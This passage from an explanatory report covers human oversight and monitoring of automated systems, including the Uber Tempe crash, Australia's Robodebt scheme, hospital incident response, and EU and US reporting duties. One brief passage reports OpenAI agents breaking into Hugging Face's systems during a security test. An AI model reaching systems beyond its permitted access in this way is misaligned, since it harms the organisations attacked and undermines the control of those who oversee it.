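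The car, a Volvo, came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another if they conflicted. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in a good result.

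The operator was looking down from about six seconds before impact until one second before. Records show that her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been attending to the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction at that time. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause.

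The NTSB also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its operators and a failure to guard against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that usually works. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Uber could have detected the operator's inattention from video, which showed that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the centre console. But it checked such videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no evidence that it had ever checked hers.

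Uber's earlier accidents gave little warning of the deadly crash. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, but in 33 of them another vehicle struck the test car. Arizona could not have learned much from them. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state bodies investigators asked had collected no safety information from companies testing self-driving cars.

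Uber resumed testing nine months later with two people in each car, Volvo's safety systems switched on and no braking delay. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at up to 25 mph instead of 45. The result therefore did not show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

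### Robodebt: complaints that did not stop the harm

Nobody had reported the operator's inattention at Tempe, but many people complained about Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used automation to claim back welfare payments. Thousands of people received doubtful debts, and the government continued the scheme for almost three more years despite the complaints. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who points out that Robodebt was not technically an AI system, and iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* describes it as a rigid set of business rules. Its lessons about human checks and complaints still apply to AI systems.

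A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the scheme in July 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces much of the report's overview. The Department of Human Services had long compared what people on benefits said they earned with what their employers told the tax office. Each year it used to select the roughly 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and strongest signs of overpayment. An officer examined each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details of individual payments.

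Under Robodebt, the department aimed to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible. People had to explain the discrepancy themselves online. If they did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the software spread their earnings evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her $13,000, averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, is $500 a fortnight. The software would record her as earning $500 in each fortnight she was out of work, and she could receive a demand to repay part of a benefit she was entitled to. The law based entitlement on actual fortnightly income, and in 2014 government lawyers had raised concerns about averaging.

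Widening the reviews probably also made them less accurate. The commission thought officers had already found most of the overpaid money by checking the 20,000 most suspicious files each year. The remaining discrepancies would then have included fewer large debts, so a method that treated a discrepancy as proof of debt was more likely to be wrong.

In 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some letters went to old addresses, and some people did not understand what they had to do. The system raised debts anyway when it received no reply. By 27 January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online process.

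AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts. But having a person approve each debt would not have been enough, because staff in an early version in 2015 also relied on the tax office's figures when people did not reply. The old check was better because officers gathered evidence that the computer lacked.

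The department also made errors hard to report. It deliberately left the responsible team's telephone number out of its letters, to push people online, and its debt notices did not explain how the debts were calculated. The problem still became public quickly. The department began sending 20,000 letters a week in September 2016, and by December the press had published many stories about wrong debts, including one about a young man's suicide. That month the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community organisations, wrote to the minister and identified averaging as a source of the errors.

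The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme at the start of 2017. Instead, ministers defended it and attacked its critics in the media. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, the Department of Social Services at first provided a new legal opinion supporting averaging but not the 2014 advice against it. When the Ombudsman pressed for the earlier advice, officials provided it along with an untrue explanation of why the concerns in it no longer applied.

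Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* says that many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging during the scheme. A successful appeal could help the person who brought it, but the department kept using the method on others. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. In 2020, it settled a class action and decided to cancel the debts that relied on averaging.

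Several of the 57 recommendations from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) aim to get such warnings to people who can act on them. They include better ways for frontline staff to raise problems and a system for telling the department's head about important tribunal decisions. The commission also asked the government to consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions, which would let someone outside the department find faults without waiting for complaints.

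## What happens after an alarm: procedures and legal duties

An alarm or an incident report protects people only if someone acts on it. In the Robodebt case, officials who could have stopped the scheme received clear warnings and kept it running. A hospital can reduce this risk by deciding before release who will respond to an alarm, how quickly, and what they may do without asking permission.

### The steps of a response

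A full response has nine steps:

1. Confirm the signal, in case the fault is in the monitor.
2. Limit the harm, for example by warning staff or switching the system off.
3. Choose a fallback, which is the procedure staff use while the system is off or unreliable.
4. Find past cases that the fault may have affected.
5. Notify the people, companies and authorities who need to know.
6. Find the cause.
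7. Repair the fault.
8. Test the repair.
9. Restart the system or retire it.

The order can change. If a fault could kill someone within the hour, staff should limit the harm before they have confirmed the signal.

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) recommends defining failure in advance and planning how to remove a failing system safely. The plan should also cover the loss of technical support, for example if the supplier goes out of business. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives examples of thresholds, including a difference in accuracy of more than 10% between groups of patients and a population stability index above 0.25. The index measures how much the mix of patients has changed, and only a large change would exceed 0.25. For example, if a hospital divides its patients into two age groups, the share over 65 would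 have to rise from 40% to about 65%.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a sepsis model that scores its 300 inpatients every hour. The model normally raises about 40 alerts a day, and one in five is correct. Before release, the hospital decides that fewer than 21 or more than 59 alerts in a day will trigger a response. It also authorizes the on-call senior doctor to restrict the model or switch it off without waiting for a committee.

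Just after midnight one Monday, the laboratory changes its software, and results for lactate, a sign of poor blood flow, stop reaching the model. The model treats the missing values as normal and raises only 14 alerts that day. The low count sets off the alarm 24 hours after the fault began.

| Time after the alarm | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | On-call engineer | Confirms that patient numbers are normal but every lactate value is missing |
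| 45 minutes | On-call senior doctor | Tells the wards that the model is missing cases, and leaves it on |
| 1 hour | Senior nurse | Starts the fallback: nurses check the 60 patients with a fever or a racing pulse every four hours |
| 4 hours | Data scientist | Recalculates the scores with the correct lactate values and lists 30 patients who should have had an alert |
| 6 hours | Patient-safety officer | Notifies the vendor and checks which legal deadlines apply |
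| 1 day | Engineer and vendor | Find the cause and repair the connection |
| 1 to 3 days | Data scientist | Runs the repaired version silently and checks that it raises about 80 alerts in two days, not 28 |
| 3 days | Senior doctor | Restarts normal use and ends the fallback |

If one in five of the missing alerts would have been correct, about six of the 30 patients are developing sepsis, so doctors should see everyone on the list immediately. The hospital should tell the vendor early because other hospitals may have the same fault. The hospital lost a day by relying on a daily count of alerts. A check for missing laboratory values could have raised the alarm within an hour or two.

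Infor's *AI popełniła poważny błąd*, a Polish guide to the EU rules, lists what investigators need to establish to find the cause of a harm: the data the system received, its output, who saw the output, how they understood it and what they did next. The engineer should therefore save the faulty version of the system and its records before repairing anything.

Returning to an earlier version of the software is often the quickest repair. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital platform where a model that crosses a preset limit is validated again in silent mode. If that does not resolve the problem, the hospital returns to the earlier version. Doing so would not have helped with the lactate fault, because the earlier version would have been missing the same values.

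### When switching off is dangerous

The doctor in the example left a faulty model running. If its 14 daily alerts are as accurate as before, about three of them point to real cases, and switching the model off would lose those too. Leaving it on is right only if staff stop treating the absence of an alert as reassurance, which the experiments on reliance suggest is difficult. With other faults, the doctor should switch the software off immediately, for example if it starts recommending ten times the correct dose of a drug.

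The fallback also has to be something the staff can do. The model scores 300 patients an hour. If a nurse needs three minutes for each patient, matching that by hand would take 15 nurses working full time. One nurse can check 60 patients every four hours, since that takes three hours. With this fallback, however, nurses may miss patients whose sepsis begins without a fever or a racing pulse.

Switching off an AI system is more dangerous when a hospital has reorganised its work around it. If a screening programme adopted the Córdoba trial's AI strategy and cut its staff to match the 63.6% fall in workload, switching the software off would leave the remaining radiologists with about 2.7 times as many readings. The programme could delay appointments for a few weeks while it found more radiologists, but an emergency department can't delay treating patients with sepsis.

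Staff can also lose their skills, as Bainbridge warned, so a hospital should practise working without the model. It could do this on one ward for a planned shift, while a second team watches the alerts in case the ward's staff miss a patient.

### Stanford's framework

*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Stanford Health Care uses to connect monitoring with action. Each system has a plan that sets out what to measure, when to review it, who must act if the measurements change and what they should do. The framework includes three kinds of monitoring, and OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of the paper, lists the staff responsible for each.

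| Monitoring | Question | Who acts | Sign of the lactate fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Is the system running, and are its data arriving? | Data and software engineers | Laboratory values are missing |
| Performance | Are its outputs still accurate? | Data scientists and clinical computing specialists | More patients develop sepsis without an alert |
| Impact | Do staff and patients benefit? | Business analysts and the managers who own the system | Patients wait longer for antibiotics |

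The integrity check gives the earliest warning here, but it would find nothing wrong if the data arrived correctly and the patients had changed.

OwnYourAI reports that Stanford has monitoring plans for 12 systems and describes two reviews. One covered a language model that identifies hospital patients who may benefit from hospice care. Stanford reviewed the model's integrity, performance and impact, then expanded its use. The other covered a model that looks for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. According to Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease*, when the model predicts the disease, staff ask the patient about symptoms, and the patient's doctor may then refer them to a specialist clinic. The review found that some of these steps were falling short of their targets. Stanford changed the process,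 and more patients with the disease received a full assessment.

Monitoring only the model's accuracy would not have revealed that problem, because a correct prediction does not help a patient whom nobody assesses. OwnYourAI gives no figures for the improvement, and its account is second-hand. An increase in assessments also does not show that patients became healthier.

According to the summary, Stanford considers retraining or retiring a model when its performance falls outside an acceptable range of 75% to 125%. If this range applies to positive predictive value, a model that started at 20% could move between 15% and 25%. An upper limit can be useful because an unexpected improvement may mean that staff have changed how they record the disease.

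Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring is expensive for hospitals with few resources and that departments may disagree about what counts as success. Scientific American quotes their co-author Nigam Shah asking whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20%.

### Layers of oversight

Stanford's framework divides the work by what staff measure, while *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides it by who can intervene and what they can change. In real-time oversight, a person corrects or stops individual outputs. In systemic oversight, people examine many cases and then change the model, the staff's training or the way the work is organised. In compliance oversight, someone enforces the law and the hospital's contracts. For the sepsis model, the nurse would do the first, the data scientist the second and the patient-safety officer the third.

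One person can work in more than one layer. A radiologist might override a wrong reading and also report that the software keeps making the same mistake. The report matters because overriding one reading doesn't fix the software for the next patient.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three standards for effective oversight, each more demanding than the last:

- **Handover:** the person can take over when the system fails or reaches its limits.
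- **Error detection:** the person can recognise a wrong output and decide whether to override it.
- **Joint performance, or synergy:** the person overrides wrong outputs and accepts right ones, so that the two together can do better than either alone.

A radiologist who can read scans unaided meets the standard for handover but may still accept wrong advice from an AI, as the mammography experiments showed. On average, people working with AI also fell short of synergy, which means doing better together than either does alone. If a policy requires "human oversight" without choosing a standard, a hospital could comply by employing someone who can take over but rarely notices when to do so.

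To detect an error, an overseer must have the right information, notice it and understand it. To intervene, they need authority, skill and an action they can take in the time available. Uber's operator at Tempe had the authority to brake, but the software did not give her the information in time.

Gaube and colleagues applied a template based on the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that each of two overseers would leave a problem to the other. These exercises can reveal gaps in a plan, but they do not measure whether the framework reduces harm.

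### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act turns much of this into law for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, critical infrastructure and medicine. It separates the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, from the deployer, which uses it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text with the latest changes. Four articles matter most here:

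| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the system in use |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the national authority |

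Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, overseers should be aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's logs for at least six months. That may be too short for cancer screening, where a missed tumour can take years to appear. By then, a hospital that kept logs for only six months could not check what the software had reported.

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Because indirect harm counts, a provider can't avoid reporting just because a doctor made the final decision. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* says the provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident,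 or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete.

Article 26 also requires a deployer to inform the provider and the authority and suspend use of a system if it has reason to think the system poses an unacceptable risk even when used as instructed. The doctor who left the sepsis model running might have to switch it off, even if three useful alerts a day would be better than none. A hospital that depends on such a system can obey the law without leaving its patients unprotected if it has prepared a workable fallback.

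### When the duties apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the EU's timetable in July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the main duties for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. These dates apply to Articles 14 and 26.

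Whether Articles 72 and 73 were postponed is less clear. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the parts of the Act that the EU did not postpone began to apply on 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* includes monitoring and incident reporting for AI in regulated products among these parts, but its *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* refers to a grace period. If these duties were not postponed, a company could have to report incidents two years before the main rules for the same product apply. A company that waits until 2028 to set up a reporting procedure therefore takes a legal risk.

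The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments on how Article 73 should work. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, object that the draft guidance assumes one system causes one incident. Their example is pricing software in Germany's fuel market, where programs reacted to each other and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. No single program had to malfunction, so each provider could conclude that it had nothing to report.

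Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have a separate duty to report incidents if their models pose a systemic risk. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the break-in reportable under the Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

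### Duties for medical devices

Medical AI in Europe must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (Cuocolo, Bernardini and colleagues, 2025) describes its main requirements. Manufacturers must collect evidence on a device throughout its life, report and investigate serious incidents, and look for trends in less serious ones. Trend reporting could reveal poor calibration, which is often hard to see in reports of single cases.

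For medical devices, Article 73 of the AI Act covers only breaches of fundamental rights, so deaths and injuries are reported under the device regulation. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes a similar arrangement for banks and other financial companies. This avoids duplicate reports, but if a model both injured patients and discriminated against them, a hospital might have to report it to two authorities.

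In the United States, Part 803 of the federal device rules sets the deadlines for reports to the FDA. The table compares the deadlines for manufacturers. The European device deadlines come from the 2017 regulation.

| Event | EU AI Act, where it applies | EU device regulation | US device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 10 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| Serious injury | 15 days | 15 days, or 10 if unexpected | 30 days |
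| Malfunction that hurt nobody but could seriously injure someone | No Article 73 report | 15 days | 30 days |
| Wider danger | 2 days for widespread infringements or critical infrastructure | 2 days for a serious public health threat | 5 working days if urgent action is needed to prevent substantial harm |

Under the third row, the device rules could still require a report on the lactate fault even if doctors found all six patients in time. US hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer within ten working days, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. They do not have to report malfunctions that injured nobody, so the FDA may have to rely on the manufacturer to report a near miss.

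These duties also depend on whether the software is legally a medical device. *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices* (Armoundas and Singh, 2026) explains that software is typically a device if it recommends a diagnosis or treatment for a particular patient, and typically isn't if it organises information that a person can check independently. A vendor's disclaimer does not settle whether the software is a device. If a summary tool that isn't a device leaves out a drug allergy, any resulting harm may never enter the FDA's database.

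Under FDA guidance, a manufacturer can also submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to a model and how the company will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. This could shorten the time a hospital spends on its fallback while the model is repaired, but only for faults the company anticipated.

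### Duty and practice

Monitoring in practice falls well short of these rules. Dolin and colleagues cite a figure of 9% for the share of FDA-registered AI tools with a surveillance plan. Manufacturers may monitor some of the other 91% without publishing a plan, but a hospital often can't find out what they are checking.

Hospitals don't reliably check the AI systems they use. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous check for drift. It also reports that 47.4% of hospitals did not evaluate accuracy after deployment. If both figures cover the same hospitals, at least one in 20 monitored their AI without evaluating its accuracy.

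*Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* reports interviews that help explain this. Most institutions improvised their model monitoring. One informatics chief said that their hospital had monitored nothing about five years earlier, and had then settled for checking at least once a year. With a yearly check, the lactate fault could have lasted for months.

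The duties under European rules are not widely known either. Cuocolo and colleagues cite a survey in which only 29% of radiologists who used AI devices, and 10% of those who did not, considered themselves familiar with the device regulation and its surveillance rules. A panel of 14 experts then agreed on 12 recommendations, including that hospitals should organise data collection themselves instead of relying on individual doctors to volunteer data, and that providers should review the data every six to 12 months and present the results to users.

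Making one person responsible for each model is a cheaper remedy than new software. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends a named steward for each model and a board that can pause, recalibrate or retire it. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) describes organisations that give each model a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist. Sharing the work brings in more expertise, but one of the three still needs the authority to act at any hour.

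### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that oversight rules can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect. An agency can then defend a flawed system by pointing to the person who checks it. If the system causes harm, that person may take the blame for a decision made by the agency or the vendor.

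Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its planned form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency would need approval before it could start using the algorithm.

Gaube and colleagues agree with critics that oversight is sometimes beyond human ability, and that a bad arrangement can give people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. But they reply that oversight can involve more than one person at a screen. For example, a data scientist with a year of results can detect a slow decline in the system's performance that a nurse may be unable to see. They would also judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which goes further than Articles 14 and 26. The Act requires overseers to have competence and authority, but neither article requires a hospital to measure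 how many errors the overseers catch.

Whether a rule requiring human checks reduces harm depends on what an organisation would do without it. If the organisation would use the system anyway, even a weak check may prevent some harm. But the rule does damage if it leads the organisation to adopt a system it would otherwise have rejected, or to neglect a better safeguard. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A company that relied only on human approval because a rule required it would have chosen the weaker protection.

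Robodebt supports arguments both for and against human checks. Removing the officers who gathered evidence did harm, but adding officers only to approve each debt would have made the scheme look more careful without making it more accurate.

Green's demand for evidence may delay a useful system while an agency tests the people who oversee it. A hospital could shorten the delay by testing its staff with planted errors during a trial period. It would need to repeat the test after release, since staff may check less carefully once they trust the system.
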